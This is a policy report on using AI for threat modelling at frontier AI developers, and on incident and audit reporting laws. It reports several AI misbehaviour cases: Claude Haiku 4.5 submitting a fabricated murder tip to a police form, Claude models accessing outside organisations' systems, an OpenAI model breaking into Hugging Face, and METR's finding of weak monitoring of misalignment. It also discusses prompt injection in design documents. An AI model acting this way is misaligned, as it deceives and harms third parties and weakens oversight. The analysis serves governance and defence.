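STRIDE has six broad threat categories, while ATT&CK has hundreds of specific attack techniques. It is much easier to tell that a system faces "information disclosure" than to tell how an attacker would cause it, but a security tester needs to know how. A buyer told that a tool is 98 per cent accurate therefore needs to know which list was used to test it.

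The percentages in the table measure recall, the share of real threats that a tool finds. Precision is the share of the tool's threats that are real. A tool can raise its recall by listing almost everything. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small models, in 52 configurations, on sorting six threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. In one configuration, a model with a billion parameters selected 29 of the 30 possible labels in its usable answers. These included all 13 correct labels, so its recall was perfect, but the other 16 were wrong.

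The researchers' main score counted both kinds of error and penalised unusable answers. Among the runs without random variation, the best score was 68.75 per cent, from a model with 8 billion parameters that found 11 of 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. The study is weak evidence of how well the best current tools find threats, because the researchers supplied the threats, asked only for labels, and did not test any large frontier models.

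Even a tool that works fairly well can have low precision. The blog post *Threat Modeling with LLMs* describes a small test at Carnegie Mellon University of a tool that interviews developers about their system. A second model decides when the tool has enough information, and a person verifies the details. On one sample application, the tool found 86 per cent of the known threats, but only 46 per cent of the threats it listed were on the reference list. For StrideGPT, an existing tool, the figures were 43 and 14 per cent respectively. According to the post, the main problem with existing tools was that models invented details about systems they knew little about, and the sample was too small to mean much.

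Some apparent false alarms may be real threats that the experts missed. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a test of the models o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models proposed some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's. Researchers will therefore underestimate a tool's precision if they count every unlisted threat as an error, but ignoring false alarms may make the tool look far more useful than it is.

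Results also depend on the age of the model. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports that the tools it tested on banking systems had precision below 60 per cent and recall below 30 per cent, while a model trained for the task exceeded 70 per cent on both. Pi and colleagues tested eight much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in 320 trials. They asked the models to work out how someone could attack cars that researchers had already hacked, after removing the reports of those hacks from the database and hiding the cars' names. The models could produce high-level attack scenarios but still needed human experts for the details of carrying them out.

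Even those models were about a year old by December 2026, and developers had released considerably stronger ones since, so the published scores probably underestimate what a tool with the latest model can do. Better models may also reduce the need for elaborate software around them. When Leo and colleagues gave the whole job to a single model in one request, the individual items were as good as ThreatForest's or better, though ThreatForest's coverage was broader. The Carnegie Mellon blogger expects a modern coding agent to match or beat the interview tool by reading the code directly.

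Missing information is harder to fix. If a developer leaves its vendors' feedback platform out of the diagram, a stronger model may analyse the rest of the system well and still miss the platform. An agent that can search the developer's code and deployment records might find it, but only if those records include it and the developer gives the agent access to them.

### Gaps in the methods

A tool can also miss threats because the method it follows doesn't cover them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI to a small company's real system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. They checked the results against OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. Nine of the ten risks were relevant to the system.

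All three methods identified leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data and attacks that exhaust computing resources. Two also identified prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, so they covered four of the nine risks. None identified the other five: supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its hidden instructions, misinformation and excessive agency (giving an AI system too much power to act on its own). Seven members of the company's development team also rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, such as staff who rely too much on a model's answers.

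The study covered one system, and the researchers may have undercounted because they left a category blank when the match was unclear. They also applied the methods themselves, with only one partly automated, so the study does not measure how well AI does the work. Still, an AI tool that follows the same methods is likely to have the same gaps. ThreMoLIA reduces this risk by drawing on seven threat frameworks, including OWASP's list for language models.

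The gaps matter to frontier developers. The unauthorised access to Anthropic's models in spring 2026 came through workers at outside vendors, which is both a supply-chain and a human problem. Excessive agency has also become a higher priority, rising to third place on OWASP's 2026 list, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Practitioners' votes determined three quarters of that ranking and data from 6,639 incidents determined the rest. Both pointed to systems that act on their own as a growing source of damage.

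STRIDE fits language models imperfectly. Infosecurity Magazine explains that STRIDE's creators assumed software would behave the same way every time, whereas an attack on a language model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. People use language models because they can follow written instructions, and prompt injection exploits that ability, so developers can probably never eliminate the threat. An auditor can measure how often such attacks succeed but cannot certify that they will always fail.

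### What practitioners think

Companies that sell the tools are the most enthusiastic about them. Apiiro argues that AI coding agents now change software too quickly for monthly workshops with people and diagrams (Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists*, 2026). A competitor, ThreatModeler, cites a survey of 250 respondents in which, in 24 per cent of cases, threat modelling of AI-written code happened only after the code existed. It also says that a global financial firm using its platform halved the effort it spent on threat modelling (Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler introduces Nexus to automate threat modeling with AI governance*, 2026). ThreatModeler does not name the firm or say whether the firm's threat models got better or worse.

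The vendors are right that speed matters, since a threat model that is months out of date may omit a new data centre or supplier. *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that ThreatModeler's newer product looks for changes in a system's design and proposes updates for a person to review. Large companies are adopting such methods too. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) points to an account of how the travel company TUI used Amazon's AI services to support threat modelling by more than 100 teams.

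Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely cited textbook on threat modelling, is more sceptical about the quality of the results. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he criticises a threat model that Claude wrote for a piece of code. Claude found serious flaws, including passwords stored in plain text, but its list of assets at risk mixed targets, methods of attack and consequences. Shostack calls the result a bad threat model that was "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

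This is only one example, from a simple prompt. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Shostack accepts that AI might improve security where the alternative is no threat modelling or threat modelling by untrained people. He expects better results from tested prompts and retrieval than from casual conversation with a chatbot. Shostack has commercial interests on both sides, since he sells training in threat modelling and has advised IriusRisk, a tool maker that combined with ThreatModeler in 2026.

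Both camps want people to review the output, but they may disagree about how much those people need to know. TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI* recommends using AI to reconstruct missing documentation and says human oversight is still critical. Relying on that oversight is risky if the reviewer doesn't know the system well enough to notice a component the AI invented. Yun, who helps teach Shostack's courses, found that every student was at least a little confused about language models, including those who used them every day.

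In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters and refers to the particular system. A reviewer can look for these qualities, but a false threat can have all of them. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment in which participants try to separate real threats from bogus ones, and some participants get advice from a language model. They predicted that those who trusted the model's first answer would accept more bogus threats. In one of their bogus examples, an attacker without an account submits malicious code to a company's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The threat sounds plausible, but the repository's owner can turn on a setting that blocks the attack. A reviewer who didn't know about that setting would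 probably approve the threat.

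## Setting rules for AI-assisted threat modelling

Human review alone may not catch an AI's mistakes, so anyone who intends to rely on an AI-written threat model needs rules for how people and AI produce it. Card payment assessors and financial auditors have guidance on using AI, but it doesn't cover threat modelling.

### What existing rules cover

The closest match is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), for assessors who check companies against the payment card standards. Assessors may use AI to read documents and logs or to draft a report, but must not use it to decide whether a company meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements or carry out inspections. The guidelines leave the card standards unchanged, but the council's programme rules make the lead assessor and their firm responsible for the assessment, including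 any errors the AI introduces.

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates the auditors of company accounts. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers how audit firms should test AI tools and review their output. The FRC described it in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance only explains how existing standards apply and creates no new ones. But the existing standards are binding, so a firm that relied on an untested tool could still breach its duty to manage the quality of its audits.

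The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to the audit software company Fieldguide. Its binding rules on using technology to analyse electronic data apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, and it has published examples of how to check electronic evidence (PCAOB, 2025). But the accountants' association CalCPA points out that the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed that its existing standards are sufficient for AI.

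Security guidance on threat modelling mostly concerns what to examine. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a company's policy requires AI-specific threat modelling or an alternative, and then inspect the threat models for a sample of its AI models. These steps are voluntary and are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the threat model. NIST's draft guide to threat modelling dates from 2016, before today's language models. British and American cyber security agencies advised AI developers in 2023 to model the threats to their systems, but that advice is also voluntary and sets no conditions for using AI to do it.

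The rules proposed below are therefore inferences from research on the tools and from the guidance for card assessors and auditors. They would bind a developer if a regulator adopted them. They could also bind a developer that wrote them into its published framework, which California law requires large developers to follow.

### Five rules and the failures they prevent

1. A named person approves the threat model and answers for it.
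2. The company records which AI model and version it used, with all prompts and inputs.
3. The company tests the tool on systems with known flaws before first use and after every change of model.
4. People list the threats they can think of before they see the AI's list.
5. The company keeps every rejected threat, with the reason and the name of the person who rejected it.

If no named person is responsible for checking the AI's output, everyone involved can assume that somebody else did it. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) describes a threat modelling method from the security firm Oak Security that treats AI output as "candidate analysis" until a senior reviewer approves it. Every threat must refer to a source or a part of the system. If the reviewer can't trace a claim, they remove it, rewrite it as an assumption or record it as an open question. This should catch many of the components that language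 models invent. People also make the final decisions on how severe each threat is and whether an attacker could exploit it. Beyer developed the method in professional practice and hasn't tested it in a controlled study. He accepts that reviewers may still trust the AI too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

The records in rule 2 let people find out why a threat model failed. The company needs to correct its system records if the diagram was incomplete, or the tool if the AI overlooked something in the diagram. The FRC's earlier guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), has a similar purpose. According to GRC Report's *AI in Audit Gets a Reality Check with FRC's New Guidance*, an audit file should show why the auditors used a tool, which version they ran and how its output informed the audit.

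Testing prevents a company from relying on a tool just because it worked well on someone else's system or with last year's model. A company can use the method of Adamov and colleagues, who withheld the list of known flaws from the tool until they scored its answers, and ran each configuration three times because a language model's output varies. The company should also count false alarms, and plant the flaws in a private test system that the model is unlikely to have seen during training.

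Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 planted flaws in June and only 13 after an update in July. The company should stop relying on the new version until it knows why, and should recheck any threat models written with it. The FRC suggests recertifying a tool after an update that materially alters its performance. But a company can't know whether performance has changed until it tests, so rule 3 requires a test after every change of model. The company should also retest after rewriting the standard prompt. Shostack warns on the Shostack + Friends Blog that small changes in wording that mean nothing to a person can dramatically alter a language model's behaviour.

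Recording why a threat was rejected matters because the reason can stop being true. If a reviewer dismisses an attack because a setting blocks it, and an engineer later turns that setting off, the company can see from the record that it needs to reconsider the threat. The rule should also cover threats that people listed and then dropped after seeing that the AI hadn't mentioned them. Otherwise, the AI's omissions could lead people to discard good ideas without a record.

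### Why people should list threats first

Rule 4 takes the most time, so it needs the strongest justification. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who see an AI's list look for more hazards of the kind the AI found, spend most of their effort checking its entries, and doubt their own ideas when the AI hasn't listed them. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole task.

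Siddique built a mathematical model of these effects. In the worked example, an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI alone finds 65 per cent. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, they find only 68 per cent between them. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find 90 per cent. On these assumptions, the AI would have to find about 84 per cent by itself before starting from its list did no harm. (Siddique gives 74 per cent, but the paper's own formula yields 84.)

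These figures illustrate the argument but don't prove it, because Siddique chose the inputs rather than measuring them in real safety work. Automation bias itself has better support, since earlier research has repeatedly found it in other fields. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have also proposed delaying the AI's answer as a remedy for confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. The FRC similarly suggests that a reviewer may check an AI-written list of audit risks by identifying potential risks independently.

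Rule 4 removes much of the time saving that made the tool attractive. A company could limit the extra work by applying the rule only to systems that hold or can reach model weights, and by having people list threats only for the parts that changed since the last review. The rule may also become unnecessary as AI improves. The company can check by counting the accepted threats that people listed and the tool missed. If that number stays close to zero over several reviews, people could reasonably stop making their own lists for less sensitive systems.

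### Estimating what both lists missed

Two separate lists also let the company estimate how many threats are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the frogs they catch in a pond, release them, and later see how many frogs in a second catch have marks. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposes using capture-recapture to estimate how many security flaws in software have not been found.

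Suppose people list 40 threats, the AI lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. People therefore found half of the AI's 50 threats. If the lists are independent, meaning that a threat on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other, people probably found about half of all the threats. The total is then about 80:

40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together the lists contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different threats, so about 15 are missing. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives almost the same total:

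(41 × 51) / 26 − 1 ≈ 79

The AI should not see the people's list before it finishes its own. If it saw their list and added only new threats, the two lists would not overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. Once both lists are final, the company can give the AI the combined list and ask what is missing.

The result is sensitive to errors in the lists and in the comparison between them. The table shows how the example changes.

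| What is different | Threats found | Total | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the original example | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| 10 of the threats that only the AI listed are false | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| 5 of the 25 matches are really pairs of different threats | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| The odds that the AI lists a threat are twice as high if people listed it too | 65 | 95 | 30 |
| Neither people nor the AI could have found a further 20 threats | 65 | 100 | 35 |

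Experts therefore need to remove false threats and check the matches before anyone calculates the total. The last two rows show a harder problem, because the lists would look the same as in the original example and the simple formula would still give 15.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

People and AI tend to find the same easy threats and miss the same hard ones, so their lists overlap more and both look more complete than they are. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from two sets of records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate will be too low if a case in one set is more likely to appear in the other. Researchers can't detect this dependence from two sets alone, so they need a third.

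People and AI can share blind spots in threat modelling for several reasons. They usually work from the same diagram, so anything missing from it will probably be missing from both lists. They may follow the same method, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that even different methods can have the same gaps. They may also have learned from the same textbook, since Shostack says that developers trained language models on his books.

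The two-approval rule has this kind of weakness. In February 2025, thieves stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the screen on which staff approved transactions, so that authorised staff approved what they believed was a harmless transaction. Beyer argues that STRIDE and similar methods concentrate on people who act without permission and neglect authorised people who are deceived or collude. If the engineers and the AI both used STRIDE to examine access to weights, they could both easily miss an attack that showed two honest approvers a false request.

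The company should therefore treat 15 as a likely minimum, and shouldn't tell its board that exactly 15 threats remain. The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to search again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated software inspections and found that the version with the small-sample correction was the best of six at guiding this decision. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. A company could decide in advance to search again whenever the estimate suggests that more than, say, 10 per cent of threats are missing. In the example, 19 per cent are estimated to be missing, so the company would search again.

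A third list would help, but it may add less than expected if it comes from a second AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

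Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though this is partly luck, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. The result still suggests that a company with several AI-generated threat lists should combine them and have people remove the false threats, rather than keep only the threats that most models listed.

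None of these studies tested threat modelling, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. For the third list, the company should prefer someone who has not seen the other two and who uses a different method, such as starting from past incidents or interviewing the staff who operate the system.

### Protecting the diagrams

A good threat modelling tool needs information about where the model weights are stored, which accounts can access them and how data leaves the organisation. A thief would want the same information. The finished threat model is even more useful to a thief, because it shows which threats still lack a safeguard.

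Under the PCI Security Standards Council's guidelines, assessors should obtain a client's consent before they use AI on its data, explain how they will handle the data, and not use the evidence to train AI systems. The assessment firm atsec goes further and prefers AI tools that run on its own infrastructure, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*. A frontier developer should likewise prefer tools that run on its own infrastructure when it analyses any diagram that shows how to reach its weights. For less sensitive systems, it could use an outside service if the contract prohibits the provider from keeping the data or training on it.

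Removing names and locations from a diagram also reduces the danger, but it can make the analysis worse. If the diagram no longer shows that a supplier holds one of the backups, the AI can't warn about that supplier.

Rule 2 adds to the problem, because the saved prompts and inputs are another copy of the diagrams. The company should restrict access to them as strictly as to the originals. It should also protect the inputs from tampering, because an insider could keep a server out of the threat model by deleting it from the diagram, and hidden instructions in a design document might cause the AI to ignore the server.

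### When a developer uses its own model

A frontier developer has good reasons to use its own model for threat modelling. The model may be among the best available, and the diagrams never have to leave the company. Using a competitor's model would reveal the developer's defences to that competitor.

But the developer trained the model, can adjust its behaviour and benefits from a reassuring answer. Under the card industry's rules, if a company uses its own AI to monitor its compliance, the assessor can't rely on that AI's assessment and has to take independent samples, examine evidence and interview staff. An auditor of a frontier developer should likewise treat a threat model from the developer's own AI as the company's work, much like Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's risk report. The threat model can help the auditor decide where to look, but it isn't independent evidence. The council also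 wants someone who did not build an AI tool to validate its output. At a frontier developer, that should exclude the teams that trained the model and those that built the software around it.

The AI used for threat modelling may also be one of the threats. A developer's threat model should cover AI agents that can reach the weights, since an OpenAI model has already broken into Hugging Face's systems. An AI assessing models of its own family might understate the danger even if it doesn't intend to deceive, for example because it learned from internal documents that assume the company's agents are trustworthy. People should therefore write the part of the threat model that covers the developer's own AI, and use the AI only to suggest additions.

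The developer could also run another company's open-weight model on its own isolated servers. This would keep the diagrams private and avoid the conflict of interest, though the model might be weaker. It would probably still miss some of the same threats as the developer's model, so it wouldn't replace the list made by people.

### How an auditor would test the rules

The auditor needs a list of every threat model the company wrote or changed during the audit period. Comparing this list with the AI tools' usage logs would show whether engineers used AI without recording it. Siddique points out that two hazard analyses can look identical on paper even if people thought hard about one and merely edited an AI's draft of the other. So the auditor has to examine how people did the work as well as the final document.

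| Rule | What the auditor does | What would be a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Asks that person to explain several threats and the decisions on them | The person can't explain them, or approved a long document within minutes |
| Records | Runs the tool again with the saved version, prompts and inputs, and compares the inputs with the live system | Records are missing, or the inputs left out a component that existed at the time |
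| Testing | Compares the dates of tests with the dates of model changes, and tries the tool on a private system with planted flaws | The company used a new version before testing it, or ignored a poor result |
| People first | Compares the time stamp on the people's final list with the log of when anyone first opened the AI's list | The people's list is later, or repeats the AI's wording |
| Rejected threats | Has an independent expert review a sample of rejections | Reasons are missing, wrong or no longer true |

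Repeat runs won't produce exactly the same text, so the auditor should look for large differences, such as a serious threat that appears in every repeat run but not in the company's version. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can't repeat the run on the same model and has to rely on the saved output.

Time stamps can't prove that people worked without AI, since an engineer could have asked a chatbot on a personal phone. The auditor can interview the engineers separately about how they thought of particular threats. With a senior manager's agreement, the auditor could also test the review by adding five bogus threats to an AI's list, removing five real ones, and counting how many of the ten changes the reviewers notice. If the reviewers accept most of the bogus threats and miss most of the gaps, the named person's signature provides little assurance, even if the paperwork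 is perfect.

A company that broke rule 4 needs people who haven't seen the AI's answers to start again from the system itself. Asking the same engineers to write their list afterwards doesn't repair the failure, because they have already seen those answers.

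## Reporting to the regulator and the public

Audits and internal tests produce evidence that few people outside the company see. The laws on frontier developers require them to share some of it through four main kinds of report. A framework sets out what the developer promises to do, and a release report describes a new model and its risks. Developers send the authorities an incident report when something has gone wrong. An audit report gives an outsider's opinion on whether the developer kept its promises.

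### The four reports compared

The table shows what each report requires, who receives it and when. The European column follows the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Report | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, on the developer's website | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Full version to the AI Office within five business days of its confirmation |
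| Release report | Public, by the day of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Full version to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | To the emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
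| Audit report | None | None | Redacted version to the public and the state, within 30 days of receipt | No yearly audit; the release report includes any available outside security reviews |

A release report in the three states must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their framework. Only the last item could clearly include the security of the weights, and a developer could cover it in a sentence. A model that the company uses only internally needs no release report.

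The three states also have the same rule on redactions. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a developer may redact, without needing approval, whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years.

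Under the European Code, a company gives the regulator its full framework and release report. It publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive material. The European regulator therefore sees more than an American state does, but the European public may see less than the American public.

### Reporting in Illinois

Illinois requires the most. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred, even if it is still investigating. New York has the same standard, which its legislators had to fight for. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's version, which gives developers 15 days to report and doesn't require them to report suspected incidents.

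In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond, such as the police.

The report to the Illinois authorities needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, say who was affected, describe the repair, or send a correction later. The European Code, by contrast, requires regular updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

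Large developers in Illinois must also send the emergency agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential, and they are the only regular reports that cover unreleased models. They are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. New York requires its office to agree to any change of schedule, but the Illinois wording does not make clear whether the agency can refuse one. The Illinois clause also covers only assessments that the developer has made, so it does not by itself require any.

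Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires one in 2028 might not publish the results until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. That would be a sensible way to find faults early, though the public might not learn of them.

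The rule on explaining redactions will be useful only if the explanations are specific. A reader learns almost nothing from "Removed for security reasons." A better note might say, "We removed two paragraphs about a way around the second approval, because the repair will not be finished until May." This doesn't tell a thief how to get around the approval, but a regulator would know that the second approval had a serious weakness and when to ask about it again.

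### The missing right to the full audit report

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no Illinois body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The agency and the Attorney General can request only a version with the permitted redactions. The Illinois General Assembly exempted full copies held by the state from freedom of information requests, which shows it expected the state might sometimes have one, but it didn't require developers to hand them over.

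If an auditor found that a contractor had unapproved access to the weights for three weeks, the developer could redact the details on cybersecurity grounds and publish only that the auditor found "a deviation in access management". The Attorney General, who alone can sue under the act, would then have to decide whether to investigate without knowing whether the deviation lasted two hours or three weeks. A court could order the developer to produce the full report during a lawsuit, but the Attorney General needs grounds to sue first. The state might also get the information from a whistleblower or by using investigative powers under other laws. It can't depend on any of these methods to supervise several companies every year.

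Officials could read the full report on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor. There is good reason not to give the state a copy, because an emergency agency is probably easier to hack than the developer is. The original RAISE Act in New York would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's approach instead.

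The Illinois act also gives the auditor no role in choosing the redactions, which the developer makes after the auditor has signed. An easy improvement would be for the auditor to state in the published version whether the redacted material would change a reader's view of the conclusion. Anthropic voluntarily made a similar commitment for its risk report on Mythos Preview, saying it would ask every internal or external reviewer who saw the redacted text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

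Other states may follow Illinois on audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final act does not. In May 2026, a New York state senator introduced a bill to add outside verification (New York State Senate, 2026).

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A recent case shows how little the incident rules cover. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect.

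Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the model's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

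No AI law required Anthropic to report it. Only California's state law was in force, and it defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as defined above;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
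- a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The false tip injured nobody, and the deception involved the police's website rather than Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws wouldn't have applied either, even if they had already been in force. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A tip that went to a spam folder would be very unlikely to qualify.

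If the tip had qualified, Anthropic's deadline would have been 13 October in California and about 1 October in New York or Illinois. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was before California's deadline but after the other. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed, because the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic would also have had to report to a state agency, but would have had no general duty to tell the organisation affected.

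The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI, responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account. It said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The task force said the process was not optional but did not specify any penalties, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The requirement fills a gap in the state laws by covering the people affected. But it was announced in a statement rather than a statute or regulation, so it's unclear how the government could enforce it.

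The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the software company Emergent's blog. This could make companies more willing to report, provided it doesn't excuse them from repairing the fault.

### Stolen weights and the injury condition

The false tip was minor, and a law could reasonably ignore it. The same definition also excludes much more serious events. The table applies that definition to three other cases, as if all the laws were in force.

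| Event | Reportable in the three states? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during tests in 2026 | No, on the published facts, since nobody was hurt | Probably, as a cyberattack involving the model, within five days |
| Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in spring 2026 | No, since they did not reach the weights and nobody was hurt | Possibly, if the breach was serious enough |
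| A spy copies a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | No | Yes, within five days |

The last row is the most important for weight security. A developer could discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied its strongest model, and none of the state laws would require it to tell anyone until somebody died or was injured. By then the time when a warning was most useful to the state would have passed, and it might be impossible to prove that the stolen model caused the injury.

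The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a better rule, which covered the theft of model weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state lost this rule when it adopted California's definition. All three states should remove the injury condition for weights, so that developers have to report any confirmed or reasonably suspected theft. If thefts are rare, this would produce few reports.

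In the meantime, the public depends on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found the first case in the table by reviewing records of past tests, and it encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). Both companies deserve some credit for this, but a company that disclosed nothing would look safer than either.

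### How withheld material changed METR's judgement

Independent reviewers sometimes see information that the public cannot. METR, the evaluation group that now has staff inside Anthropic, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In October 2026, METR published a review of a later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

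METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

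A careful reader of the public version could therefore have viewed the monitoring more favourably than METR did. The redactions may have been legitimate, but they made the company look better, and a developer that chooses its own redactions will always be tempted to choose ones that do this. Illinois officials will usually be in the same position as the public reader. If they can't see the full audit report, they should at least know whether someone independent has seen it and thinks the redacted version is fair.

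METR's review covered how models behave, so it isn't evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. The problem is likely to be worse for weight security, because developers have stronger reasons to withhold details of it.

### Whether published reports meet the law

There is little evidence on this, partly because the laws are so new. They mostly require descriptions, so even a vague framework might comply.

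In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the wording was ambiguous, the case shows how an unclear promise protects a developer. Outsiders could read both the framework and the release report and still couldn't settle whether the company had broken the law.

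Anthropic's August risk report redacted caveats about six security controls and did not name the controls. If a developer used a document like that to meet its legal duties, a regulator could ask whether the developer had adequately described "the character and justification" of the redactions. Naming the six controls might point attackers to the weaker ones, but the company could say whether the caveats described minor exceptions or serious gaps.

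Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers many subjects that the laws don't, such as training data, so a low score doesn't imply that a developer has broken them.

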